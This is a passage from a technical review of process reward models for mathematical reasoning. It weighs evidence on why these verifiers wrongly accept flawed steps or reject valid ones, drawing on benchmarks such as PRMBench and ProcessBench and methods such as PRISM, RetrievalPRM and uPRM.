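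The low figures come from an earlier version of the paper, in which 36.2 was also the PRM's score in the detailed results. Skywork-PRM-1.5B's score also rose between versions, from 31.7 to 61.1. The overall scores of the Math-Shepherd, Llemma and RLHFlow PRMs did not change, and ReasonEval-7B's rose by only 0.1, so the test data were probably the same. The researchers seem to have re-evaluated the Skywork models, perhaps with a different cut-off or after correcting an error in how they read the scores. Several tables in the current version still contain the old results.

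The 30.1% figure is therefore probably an artefact and poor evidence of strictness. But the same PRM did reject most of the correct olympiad solutions in ProcessBench. Math-Shepherd's low acceptance rate is the same in both versions of PRMBench.

### Over-crediting and the balance of labels

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that PRMs give too much credit to plausible but wrong steps because most steps in their training data are correct. They say the usual cross-entropy loss makes this worse because it treats each step separately instead of comparing correct steps with wrong ones. Most steps in PRM800K are correct, and as noted earlier, a PRM trained on it should accept steps it cannot judge.

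However, Agrawal and colleagues' main baseline, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was trained on different data, so the balance of PRM800K cannot directly explain its errors. They also fine-tuned this PRM on equal numbers of correct and wrong steps. False acceptance fell only from 69.3% to 67.3% with the usual loss, but fell to 61.8% on the same data with a loss that compares steps in pairs. Even with 132,000 balanced pairs, it was still 67.0% under the usual loss. Fine-tuning may not undo what a PRM has already learned, but these results suggest that label imbalance is only a small part of the cause.

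Not every verifier in the comparison is lenient. GenPRM-7B, a generative verifier, catches 73.9% of the wrong steps in PRMBench but accepts only 52.3% of the correct ones.

Their remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of possible next steps in the same unfinished solution. With r₊ for the score of the correct step and r₋ for the score of the wrong one, the loss is

−log σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

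The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores and falls as the gap widens. This suits a search that only has to choose the better of two steps. But scores of 0.85 and 0.80 give the same loss as scores of 0.45 and 0.40. With a cut-off of 0.5, the PRM accepts both steps in the first case and rejects both in the second. Training on this loss can therefore change how many correct steps a PRM rejects without changing how it ranks them.

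PRM800K provided about 26,000 pairs. Agrawal and colleagues raised the total to about 220,000 by taking later steps from the same solution and using them as wrong next steps. Such a step may be true, but it comes too early. In the five-number problem, suppose the solver has just found that the ten sums add up to 1056. The usual next step is to divide by four, and a lookahead pair could set this against the later statement that the middle number is 52. The PRM would then learn to score that true statement lower.

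A policy that writes short solutions might make that jump. A low score is defensible under the PRM800K instructions if a reader cannot easily fill the gap, but if the missing work is simple, the PRM has learned to penalise a valid step because of where it appears in the argument.

The training also removes pairs in which the PRM scores the wrong step higher than the correct one, because such pairs tend to make learning unstable. It then moves from pairs with a large score gap to pairs with a small one. If a PRM rejects a correct but unusual step and prefers a familiar wrong one, that pair is removed, so the training leaves out some of the examples that could best correct false rejection.

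### Fewer false acceptances, more false rejections

PRISM reduces leniency but makes false rejection worse. The table compares Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on PRMBench before and after the new training. The last column shows the score on QwQ's alternative correct solutions.

| Version | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | Alternative solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PRM | 69.3% | 4.3% | 99.7 |
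| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% | 99.6 |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% | 98.7 |

The false rejection rate triples, although Agrawal and colleagues call the rise "marginal". Because correct steps far outnumber incorrect ones, PRISM adds about 5,900 false rejections while avoiding about 2,900 false acceptances. On the alternative solutions, the score drops from 0.3 to 1.3 points below perfect, which also means about four times as many rejected steps. Over ReasonEval-7B's stages of training, false acceptance likewise fell from 78.8% to 61.7% while false rejection rose from 4.2% to 13.6%.

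The ProcessBench results seem to show the same trade-off on hard problems. The printed table conflicts with the paper's text, most likely because two column headings are swapped. If the headings are switched back, the share of correct olympiad solutions that the PRM accepts falls from 85.5% to 72.6%. The share of flawed solutions in which it locates the first error rises only from 54.6% to 58.5%.

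Agrawal and colleagues compared PRISM with the original PRM over a range of cut-offs and found that PRISM balanced the two errors better, so it does more than apply a stricter cut-off. PRISM also improved beam search, including with a Llama policy, although the PRM was trained on Qwen solutions. A small policy trained with PRISM's scores reached 42.5% accuracy on grade-school problems, compared with 31.2% under the original PRM, but did slightly worse on olympiad problems, at 4.0% compared with 5.0%.

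They defend the trade-off with an argument about best-of-N. Suppose the verifier either accepts or rejects each full solution, and the developer picks one of the accepted solutions at random. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct, α the share of wrong solutions the verifier accepts and β the share of correct solutions it rejects. As N grows, the chance that the chosen solution is correct approaches

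p(1 − β) / [ p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α ]

False acceptances keep the chance of ending with a correct solution below 1, even when there are no false rejections (β = 0). Without false acceptances (α = 0), that chance approaches 1 for any β below 1, because the policy eventually writes a correct solution that the verifier accepts. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false acceptance limits final accuracy, while false rejection only increases the number of samples needed.

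That conclusion does not hold when a verifier makes both errors, as real verifiers do. If 30% of sampled solutions are correct (p = 0.3) and the verifier accepts half of the incorrect ones (α = 0.5), the limit on accuracy is 46% with no false rejections. If the verifier also rejects half of the correct solutions, the limit falls to 30%, which is no better than choosing at random, however many samples are drawn.

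The argument also uses a single false rejection rate, β, for all problems, but false rejections can be concentrated on certain problems. If a problem can only be solved by an unusual method that the verifier always rejects, β is 1 for that problem, and the verifier will never accept a correct solution no matter how many the policy writes.

Results from Song and colleagues also cast doubt on how much these step-level errors matter for best-of-N. They used 13 of the PRMs to choose among eight solutions per problem on four benchmarks. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, which catches 13.0% of the wrong steps in PRMBench, averaged 83.2%, and Math-Shepherd, which catches 61.1%, averaged 83.8%. All 13 PRMs fell between 82.6% and 84.4%. The PRMs' errors on planted steps may affect beam search more, but they barely help predict which PRM will choose best among eight full solutions.

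### How familiarity could cause both errors

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* provides evidence that leniency depends on which model wrote the solution. The researchers prompted 21 general language models to judge their own solutions, those of other models in the same family and those of models in different families. The tasks included mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions.

The models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. Larger verifiers consistently rejected fewer correct solutions, but did not consistently accept fewer wrong ones.

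The researchers measure a verifier's benefit by its "gain", which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. Suppose half of a solver's answers are correct and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones. If it also accepts 60% of the wrong answers, 60% of the accepted answers are correct and the gain is 10 points. If it accepts only 30% of the wrong answers, the gain is 25 points. The study found that gains shrank as the solver's and verifier's solutions became more alike.

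One explanation is that verifiers treat familiarity as a sign of correctness. The gap between a PRM's logits for "correct" and "incorrect" determines its score. Suppose a valid step's content adds 1 to this gap and an invalid step's content subtracts 1, while a familiar form adds 1.5 and an unfamiliar form subtracts 1.5.

| Step | Gap | Score | Verdict at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and familiar | 2.5 | 0.92 | Accepted |
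| Invalid and familiar | 0.5 | 0.62 | Falsely accepted |
| Valid and unfamiliar | −0.5 | 0.38 | Falsely rejected |
| Invalid and unfamiliar | −2.5 | 0.08 | Rejected |

This verifier makes both errors because it accepts familiar steps and rejects unfamiliar ones, whether or not they are correct. If 95% of the correct steps and 95% of the wrong steps in a benchmark are familiar, it accepts 95% of the wrong steps and rejects only 5% of the correct ones. A verifier can therefore be extremely lenient on average and still reject every correct step that is unfamiliar. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 would stop the false acceptances but none of the false rejections.

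Shared mistakes could also explain why verifiers accept wrong solutions from similar models. A model that treats a false theorem as true may use it in its own solutions and accept it in those of a closely related model, whatever the style. Self-checking could have a similar effect. The researchers found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the solutions from Qwen3 models, so the remaining errors may have been ones those models could not detect. Neither explanation implies that the verifier would reject a correct solution because it was unfamiliar.

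As described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly rejected steps about twice as often in GPT-5's solutions as in its own, which is evidence for the other half of the pattern. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* cannot confirm that half for unusual steps, because its verifiers judged each solution only as a whole and it did not separate unusual methods from ordinary ones. Its verifiers were also prompted general-purpose language models, not PRMs trained on step labels.

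## Is a rejected step unfamiliar, or only difficult?

PRMs reject a larger share of correct steps on olympiad problems, either because the steps are unfamiliar or because they are too difficult to check. To find out which, researchers have to vary either familiarity or difficulty and hold the other fixed.

### A two-by-two test

The simplest design sorts valid steps by whether their method is common in the PRM's training solutions and whether they are easy to check. The five-number problem has an example of each combination.

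| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar method** | Each number occurs in four of the ten sums, so the five numbers total 1056 / 4 = 264. | Of all the ways to match the ten sums to the ten pairs, only 50, 51, 52, 54 and 57 work. |
| **Unfamiliar method** | Six of the ten sums are odd, so two or three of the five whole numbers are odd. | Five is not a power of two, so the sums determine the numbers, which are 50, 51, 52, 54 and 57. |

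A step that uses trial and error is familiar but can be difficult to check, because the verifier has to repeat the search or find its own proof to confirm that no other answer works. Familiarity depends on the PRM's training data and difficulty depends on its base model, so researchers would have to sort steps into unfamiliar and difficult ones again for each PRM.

The next table shows how often each view expects a PRM to reject these four steps.

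| View | Total of 264 | Search of all matchings | Parity remark | Uniqueness theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training solutions come from too few sources | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Often |
| Labels measure the chance of finishing | Rarely | Rarely | Often, if the remark misleads the completer | Rarely, since only the answer is left to write |
| Verifiers cannot follow the step | Rarely | Rarely, if such claims were usually correct in training | Rarely | Often |
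| Verifiers are too lenient | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

The parity remark distinguishes the narrow-data view from the ability argument. Checking it takes only a few small multiplications, so a PRM that rejects it but accepts the total of 264 is probably rejecting it because of the method. The uniqueness theorem can't distinguish the two views, because both predict that a PRM will reject it. A study that compared only the total of 264 with the theorem would find more false rejections for the theorem whichever view was right. The comparison of grade-school and olympiad solutions in ProcessBench is roughly this kind of study.

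The test also needs a wrong version of each step, such as "three or four of the five whole numbers are odd". A very lenient PRM would accept both versions, so accepting the valid one would not show that it had followed the argument.

### The same mathematics in another form

Rewording a solution makes its form less familiar without making the mathematics much harder. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested how rewording affects reward models that score whole responses. They took pairs of a better and a worse response from an existing benchmark, applied 28 kinds of change, and counted how often each model still preferred the better response.

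The most relevant change is to the answer format in mathematical solutions. In the original benchmark, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box, while the wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%. Their example is an easy problem in which a triangle inscribed in a circle has a diameter as one side and an angle of 14°, so the other acute angle must be 76°. According to the ability argument, verifiers rely on surface signs when they cannot follow the content, but here the format affected scores even though the mathematics was no harder.

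However, the swap does not show that reward models reject unfamiliar text, because both formats were common. The models had probably learned to associate one format with correct answers. The swap also gave that format to the wrong solution, so accuracy may have fallen because wrong solutions scored higher rather than because correct ones scored lower.

Paraphrasing had a smaller effect. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model in the standard way. It was 86.6% accurate on coding and arithmetic, and its accuracy fell by 4.9 points when another language model paraphrased the responses. Some of the loss may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores cut the loss on ordinary chat from 5.0 to 1.4 points, but did not reduce the loss on coding and arithmetic, which was 5.5 points. The training data were open-ended conversations, so training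 on paraphrases of mathematics might have helped more.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested PRMs by removing or altering parts of the input rather than rewording it. Skywork-PRM-7B chose among 16 solutions per problem on four mathematics benchmarks, and its choices were correct 67.4% of the time on average. Accuracy was 67.2% when the researchers removed the question and 64.7% when they paired each solution with the question from a different problem. The latter was about the same as the policy's 64.4% without a PRM.

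Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models rely more on learned patterns of reasoning than on understanding the problem, and they doubt that such models can judge new kinds of solutions. But a solution usually repeats the numbers it needs, so a PRM can check much of the work without seeing the question. The PRM also improved accuracy by only 3 points, which left little room for a drop. The researchers never replaced a familiar step with an equivalent unfamiliar one, so their doubt about new kinds of solutions remains untested.

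*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin et al., 2026) changed the structure of 4,687 solutions while keeping their final answers, then scored them with five PRM-style models. Math-Shepherd was the most sensitive to changes of position, with an inflation rate of 32.8% and a drop of 0.152 in the correlation between its scores and correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM reacted most to "step inflation", which presumably means adding steps, with an inflation rate of 47.6%. Because these scores rose, they support the leniency view more than the narrow-data view. The drop in correlation could still partly reflect correct steps whose scores fell.

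*Reward Under Attack* (2026) introduces a benchmark that is better suited to this question. It applies eight kinds of change to solutions from ProcessBench, so researchers could use it to count how many correct solutions a PRM rejects before and after rewording at each level of difficulty. For the Skywork PRMs, however, they would need the scores of individual steps, because the paper uses only the last step's score.

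An even narrower test of form is to change only where the steps break. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) gave four PRMs ten solutions to each AIME 2024 problem, with at most two of the ten correct. They compared two ways of dividing the solutions into steps, at blank lines and at words that signal reflection. For every PRM, the number of problems solved changed by at most one out of 30. This suggests that step division matters less than it seemed to in the coin problem described earlier, where a PRM gave one long step a very low score. But Yang and colleagues also ranked solutions by their last step's score, so the test would miss most false rejections of earlier steps.

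### Accuracy by type of reasoning

A PRM might handle common kinds of reasoning well and rarer kinds badly. *Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 2,995 flawed solutions. A specially trained model wrote solutions in which each step uses one of six kinds of reasoning, and GPT-4o then inserted errors into steps of a chosen kind. The benchmark uses the same score as PRMBench, an average of two F1 scores. For each kind of reasoning, the table gives the average score over its error types.

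| Kind of step | Average position of first error | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation (restates the problem) | 1.5 | 60.1 | 64.9 |
| Decomposition (splits it into parts) | 3.0 | 57.2 | 65.2 |
| Regathering (collects relevant facts) | 3.1 | 59.2 | 67.2 |
| Deduction (draws a conclusion) | 5.4 | 71.0 | 78.9 |
| Verification (checks earlier work) | 6.9 | 65.8 | 74.9 |
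| Integration (combines conclusions) | 7.2 | 79.2 | 81.3 |

Li and colleagues attribute the low scores for transformation, decomposition and regathering to training data dominated by more common types of steps, such as deduction. This is a version of the narrow-data view, but they infer the imbalance from the scores and do not count how often each type of step appears in any training set.

The results for o3-mini, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, count against this explanation. Li and colleagues prompted it to judge steps, so it had no PRM training data that could be unbalanced. Yet it did worse on the same three kinds of move, by about 13 points on average, the same gap as for the PRM. Errors in these moves may be harder to detect, for instance because the verifier has to identify something missing from a plan.

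The position of the error could also explain the gap. The three kinds of move with low scores are the ones where the first error comes early, and Li and colleagues found that both the Qwen PRM and o3-mini tend to flag errors late. A late flag on an early error leaves more wrong steps accepted. Math-Shepherd instead tended to flag errors too early, which suggests that it rejects correct steps near the start. That fits the view that its labels measure the chance of finishing, which is usually lowest at the start.

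For each PRM, the benchmark reports a single acceptance rate for correct steps, covering all six kinds together. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's rate is 90.8%, so it accepted most correct steps even though a model with an unusual style wrote them. The published scores don't show whether the 9.2% it rejected were concentrated in decomposition or spread evenly across the kinds.

### Recovering from an error

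In a long reasoning trace, a policy often backtracks after making a mistake. Many labelling rules don't account for this kind of recovery. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) use the rule described earlier, which counts every step after an error as wrong. They reason that later steps inherit the error.

The rule makes sense for steps that use the wrong result. Suppose a solver of the five-number problem writes 1056 / 4 = 254 and concludes that the middle number is 254 − 212 = 42. The second statement is wrong because it uses the first. The solver then writes, "But 4 · 254 is only 1016, so the total is 264 and the middle number is 52." This step corrects the mistake, but the rule still gives it and every later step a 0. If a 26-step solution makes its only error in step 5 and corrects it in step 7, the rule labels 20 valid steps as wrong. A PRM trained on such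 labels learns to give valid corrections low scores.

Such a low score can be accurate for the solution so far, which contains a false line. It becomes a false rejection when a developer uses it to judge the new step. Jia and colleagues state their rule for solutions without self-correction, and say that a simple transformation extends it to solutions that backtrack. PRM800K has few labels after the first error, so a PRM trained on it has to generalise to steps that recover from an error.

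Yang and colleagues count a step after an error as wrong if it builds on the error, but correct if it repairs the error or starts a new, error-free approach. They first tested three existing PRMs on two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one without errors and one with errors that the policy later corrected. They then measured how many correct steps each PRM accepted in 800 long solutions, using labels from OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators.

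| PRM | Solutions accepted, no errors | Solutions accepted, errors corrected | Correct steps accepted, long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% | 97.2% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% | 35.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% | 37.6% |

All three PRMs accepted fewer of the self-correcting solutions, but those solutions also differ in length and probably answer harder problems. In the same paper, solutions to grade-school problems average 6.9 steps and 2.5 words that signal reflection, such as "rethink", while solutions to AIME problems average 25.8 steps and 12.0 such words. Yang and colleagues do not report matching the self-correcting solutions with the others for difficulty or length.

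Length alone is unlikely to explain the drop. To explain it, the self-correcting solutions would have to be five to seven times as long as the others, by the same calculation as for ProcessBench, and even AIME solutions are less than four times as long as grade-school ones. But part of the drop may come from PRMs judging steps accurately. If one rejected step is enough to reject a solution, a PRM that correctly catches the original mistake also rejects the solution that later corrects it.

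The last column avoids this problem because it counts only correct steps. Skywork-PRM-7B and Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B rejected more than 60% of them. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between long reflective solutions and the shorter ones in existing training sets. However, a PRM they trained on the published Math-Shepherd data accepted 99.4% of the correct steps, and one they trained on PRM800K accepted 96.3%. Neither dataset consists of long reflective solutions, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain why the published Math-Shepherd model rejected so many correct steps. The base model, the training procedure or the cut-off must account for much of the difference.

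The PRMs that accepted nearly all the correct steps also accepted many wrong ones. Wrong steps made up 36% to 39% of those accepted by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the two PRMs that Yang and colleagues trained on existing data, so the high acceptance rates do not show that these PRMs could follow a recovery.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether labels after the first error make a difference. They trained one PRM on whole solutions and another on the same solutions cut off at the first error, then used each to choose among 8 to 64 candidates. The PRM trained on whole solutions chose correct answers for 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points more of the MATH problems, and for one or two more of the 30 AIME problems. Leaving recoveries out of the training data therefore seems to make a PRM slightly worse at choosing answers. Yang and colleagues did not test labels that mark recoveries as wrong, which could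 do more harm.

*ReasonFlux-PRM* compared a model's exploratory thinking with its polished final response. Its results allow a rough comparison between form and ability. Each PRM selected 1,000 training examples for a 14-billion-parameter model, which was then evaluated on several tests.

| PRM and the text it scored | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, full traces | 73.2 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 39.4 |
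| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, full traces | 77.0 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, final responses only | 77.8 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 40.9 |

Switching to the larger PRM raised the MATH result by 3.8 points, while using the more familiar kind of text raised it by 0.8. On each AIME paper, the larger PRM gained two problems, while the familiar text gained one in 2024 and none in 2025. These results favour the ability argument, since the same group built both PRMs and the unfamiliar text was the same for both. On GPQA-Diamond's science questions, however, only the change of text helped. The comparison lacks results for the smaller PRM on final responses, which would show whether unfamiliar text is a bigger problem for a weaker verifier. It also measures the value of the selected examples, not how many correct steps the PRMs rejected.

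### A preference for probable text

Language models used as judges offer a possible mechanism for the narrow-data view. A model assigns a probability to each token in a text, and perplexity measures how improbable the tokens are on average:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(i) )

Here n is the number of tokens and p(i) is the probability of token i given the text before it. Familiar text has low perplexity. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if every probability is 0.1, it is 10.

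*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) examined eight language models and found that GPT-4 in particular favoured its own responses. The models rated low-perplexity text higher than human raters did, whether or not the models had written it. The paper suggests that models favour their own writing because it is more familiar to them.

Developers build PRMs from language models, so a PRM could inherit this preference and score the parity remark lower than the total of 264. But the judges in this study rated whole responses, and their ratings were compared with human ratings, not with correctness. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also studies self-preference only on open-ended tasks, which often have no single right answer. A judge can check whether a mathematical step is correct, and training on step labels may weaken a preference for probable text.

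Perplexity is also a poor measure of familiarity in mathematics. A model that can divide should assign a lower probability to 1056 / 4 = 254 than to the correct 1056 / 4 = 264, so a PRM is often right to score improbable text lower. Valid steps that are hard to derive are probably also hard to predict. A correlation between perplexity and PRM scores would therefore reflect difficulty and correctness as well as familiarity. Researchers could avoid this by comparing a PRM's scores for two wordings of the same valid step, one more probable than the other.

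None of these studies varies familiarity and difficulty independently. They show that form can affect scores when the mathematics stays the same, but not whether a PRM rejects a valid, easily checked step because its method is rare. A study of that question would need about 200 valid steps for each of the four combinations of familiarity and difficulty to detect a rise in false rejection from 10% to 20% at the usual statistical standards. Adding a wrong version of each step makes 1,600, fewer than the 1,860 in Hard2Verify. Finding enough steps like the parity remark would probably take more work than labelling them, because existing benchmarks record whether a step is correct but not how rare its method is.

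## What better data and stronger verifiers have each repaired

Attempts to repair PRMs can also show why they fail. If the same model rejects fewer correct steps after training on new data, the old data caused the extra rejections. If a stronger model trained on the same data rejects fewer, the old model lacked ability. But published comparisons rarely hold either the data or the model completely fixed. Most also emphasize the F1 score on ProcessBench, which can rise while false rejection gets worse, so the two accuracies it combines are more useful.

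### Similar examples in the prompt

Zhu and colleagues built RetrievalPRM to handle unfamiliar questions and steps. Before scoring each step, it looks up labelled examples in a pool drawn from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd.

The search has two stages. In the first, a model called Sentence-BERT turns the new question and every question in the pool into vectors. The system ranks the pool by cosine similarity, which for vectors u and v is

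cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

and equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. The most similar questions go into the prompt with their solutions, in which every step carries a "+" or a "−". The second stage takes the solutions to a somewhat larger group of similar questions and picks out the steps most like the one to be scored. It searches only this group because similar wording can have different meanings. The letter "p" may stand for a prime number in one problem and a probability in another.

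In the paper's example, the PRM scores the step "there are 30 seconds in 0.5 minutes". The prompt includes a solution that converts 7.8 minutes to seconds, with its wrong result of 46 marked "−", and a correct step that converts 0.3 hours to 18 minutes. It also includes an instruction to ignore unhelpful examples.

Zhu and colleagues compared four versions, all trained on PRM800K from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The first three columns of numbers are averages over the four parts of ProcessBench.

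| Examples in the prompt | F1 | Correct solutions accepted | First errors located | Correct OlympiadBench solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 78.4% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| Similar steps | 63.0 | 86.3% | 49.7% | 82.0% |
| Similar questions | 65.0 | 82.2% | 54.0% | 77.3% |
| Both | 65.8 | 72.9% | 60.2% | 65.2% |

Adding similar steps to a prompt that already contains similar questions raises F1 by only 0.8 points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the retrieved questions already supply much of the same information. The version with both kinds of example has the highest F1 because it finds more errors, but it also rejects more correct solutions than the version with none on all four parts of the benchmark.

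Similar steps on their own cut the false rejection of correct olympiad solutions from 31.3% to 18.0%, while the share of first errors located in olympiad solutions hardly changed (46.9% and 46.0%). The narrow-data view predicts this effect, and because the base model and training labels were the same, the comparison is fairly clean evidence for that view.

One weakness of this comparison is that the pool of examples includes Math-Shepherd, which the version without examples had no access to. A similar step can also supply mathematics the PRM lacks, so it may make up for limited ability as well as unfamiliarity. Finally, the examples may simply have raised all the scores relative to the cut-off. As described earlier, changing the cut-off alone let Skywork-PRM-7B accept 16 percentage points more of the correct olympiad solutions.

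Differences in training can matter more than retrieved examples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K has the same base model as RetrievalPRM and was also trained on PRM800K, but it accepts 87.3% of the correct olympiad solutions without retrieval. That is 19 points more than the version of RetrievalPRM without examples, a larger gap than the one produced by retrieving similar steps.

Retrieval also helps least with the most unusual steps, because the pool contains few steps like them. For the parity remark in the five-number problem, the system might retrieve steps that mention odd numbers for another purpose. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that similar text does not imply similar mathematics. They also found that adding a third reference question made results slightly worse, perhaps because it was less relevant or made the prompt too long.

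### Filtering labels and choosing examples

Zhang and colleagues improved their Monte Carlo labels by keeping only solutions on which the completer and a language-model judge agreed. The resulting PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a baseline in *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025), accepts 85.5% of the correct olympiad solutions and locates the first error in 55.7% of the flawed ones. An earlier PRM from the same group, trained on unfiltered Monte Carlo labels, accepted only 28.0% of the correct solutions. This is the largest published reduction in false rejections from a change of labels, and the newer PRM also detects errors well.

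Filtering removes bad labels without replacing them. If the completer fails to reach the correct answer from an unusual step but the judge approves the step, the filter discards the solution, so the PRM learns nothing about that step. The accuracy of the remaining labels depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose, for simplicity, that the filter applies to single steps, and that the completer wrongly rejects 20% of unusual valid steps and the judge 10%.

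| Overlap between the two models' mistakes | Both accept | Both reject | Discarded | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 72% | 2% | 26% | 2.7% |
| The judge errs only where the completer does | 80% | 10% | 10% | 11.1% |

In the second case, the filtered labels are slightly worse than the judge's labels alone. The two models are most likely to make the same mistake on unusual steps, since both may have been trained on similar solutions.

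Han and colleagues tested the effect of the choice of training solutions. Three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each generated 32 solutions to each of 3,500 MATH questions. The researchers built sets of 40,000 examples from these solutions and used each set to train the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

| Solutions chosen for | Step labelled as the error | F1 on ProcessBench |
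|---|---|---|
| Low similarity to one another | Most uncertain error | 36.7 |
| High uncertainty | Most uncertain error | 40.3 |
| High uncertainty | First error | 40.7 |
| Not specified, presumably high uncertainty | A random step | 23.5 |

Choosing solutions that differ from one another did 3.6 points worse than choosing uncertain ones, contrary to what the narrow-data view would recommend. But both sets included solutions from three models, so neither was as narrow as PRM800K. Which step was labelled mattered much more than which solutions were chosen, with labelling the first error beating labelling a random step by about 17 points. Han and colleagues report only F1 scores for this comparison, so it is unclear whether either choice reduced false rejection.

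Their measure of uncertainty may also select for something else. They convert the log-probabilities of a solution's n tokens into weights z(i) that add up to 1, and compute

u = −Σ z(i) · log z(i)

If the model is certain of every token, all the weights are 1/n and u reaches its maximum, log n, which is 4.61 for 100 tokens. If half of those tokens have a probability of only 0.1, the model is less certain, but u falls to 4.22. A solution with 200 certain tokens scores 5.30. If the researchers' code follows the printed formula, the "uncertain" solutions were largely the long ones, and the experiment may show that longer solutions make better training data.

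Han and colleagues' labelling method treats unusual steps differently depending on whether the solution reaches the right answer. If it does, they label every step correct, so a completer that cannot follow an unusual step has no influence on the label. If the answer is wrong, they test steps in order of how sharply the writer's uncertainty rose, and an unusual but valid step may come first. If the completer does badly enough from that step, they give it and every later step a bad label.

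### Training without step labels

Some methods published in 2026 do without human step labels and without sampled completions for each step. Gadetsky and colleagues go furthest, since their PRM, uPRM, does not need the final answers either. It relies on judgements that a general language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, can already make. To test the idea that step j is the first error, they write a "+" after each earlier step and a "−" after step j, then add up the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to those marks:

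S(j) = log p⁻(j) + Σ log p⁺(t), summed over all t < j

If the solution has no error, every mark is a "+". The simplest judge chooses the verdict with the highest total probability, which biases it against long solutions. Suppose the model gives every step a 0.8 chance of being correct. For a seven-step solution, "no error" has a probability of 0.8⁷, or 0.21, slightly more than the 0.20 for an error in the first step. For eight steps, "no error" falls to 0.17, so the judge flags the first step even though the model rates every step as probably correct. Correct OlympiadBench solutions are longer still, averaging 8.7 steps.

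Gadetsky and colleagues score several marked solutions in one prompt, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. They then train uPRM to choose the verdicts with the highest joint score, using the solutions in PRM800K without their labels.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge, correct solutions accepted | 75% | 61% | 46% | 44% |
| uPRM, correct solutions accepted | 89% | 72% | 55% | 48% |
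| Simple judge, first errors located | 37% | 33% | 22% | 19% |
| uPRM, first errors located | 44% | 41% | 35% | 34% |

Both errors became less common with the same base model and no outside labels. The base model could evidently judge more of these steps correctly than the simple judge did, so a high false rejection rate does not establish that a model has reached the limit of its ability. Still, uPRM rejects 45% of the correct olympiad solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which learned from human labels on the same dataset, rejects 12.7%. Its base model is half the size but specialised in mathematics.

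Gadetsky and colleagues provide a better control, a supervised PRM trained on the human labels from the same base model as uPRM. When choosing among eight solutions, the supervised PRM averaged 60.0% on three benchmarks and uPRM averaged 60.1%. But all ten PRMs in that test scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the test could hardly have detected a difference in false rejection.

A second method needs the final answers but no completions. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, label a step by how much it shifts a model's expectations towards the right answer A and away from M wrong answers B(m). With q for the question and s for the step, the raw label is

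r = [log p(A | q, s) − log p(A | q)] − (1/M) · Σ [log p(B(m) | q, s) − log p(B(m) | q)]

If a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves the probability of each wrong one, r is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. If the step restates the question and changes none of these probabilities, r is 0.

Lee and colleagues used the same model to label the same 80,000 solutions with this method and with the Monte Carlo method, then trained a PRM on each set of labels. The PRM trained on the new labels scored 58.8 on PRMBench, compared with 38.8 for the one trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the new method took 84% less time to produce its labels. Because the solutions were the same, more varied data cannot explain the gain. The result supports the view that Monte Carlo labels are a major part of the problem, although the PRMBench score combines both kinds of error.

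However, the new labels also measure something other than correctness. Before training, Lee and colleagues subtract the median of r, divide by the typical deviation from it, and map the result to between 0 and 1. The median step gets 0.5, so half of the steps get less than 0.5 no matter how many are correct. If the median and the typical deviation are both 0.5, a restatement gets 0.27. The researchers intend this low label to penalise redundant steps, but a true remark that does not change the model's predictions, as the parity remark might not, gets the same label. They also found the labels noisy for first steps and got better results by combining them with Monte Carlo labels for those steps. Monte Carlo labels tend to be lowest for first steps on hard questions.

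Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, get exact labels by leaving mathematics for planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or moving parcels between cities. A planning program with a guarantee of finding the shortest solution grades every move:

| Move | Label |
|---|---|
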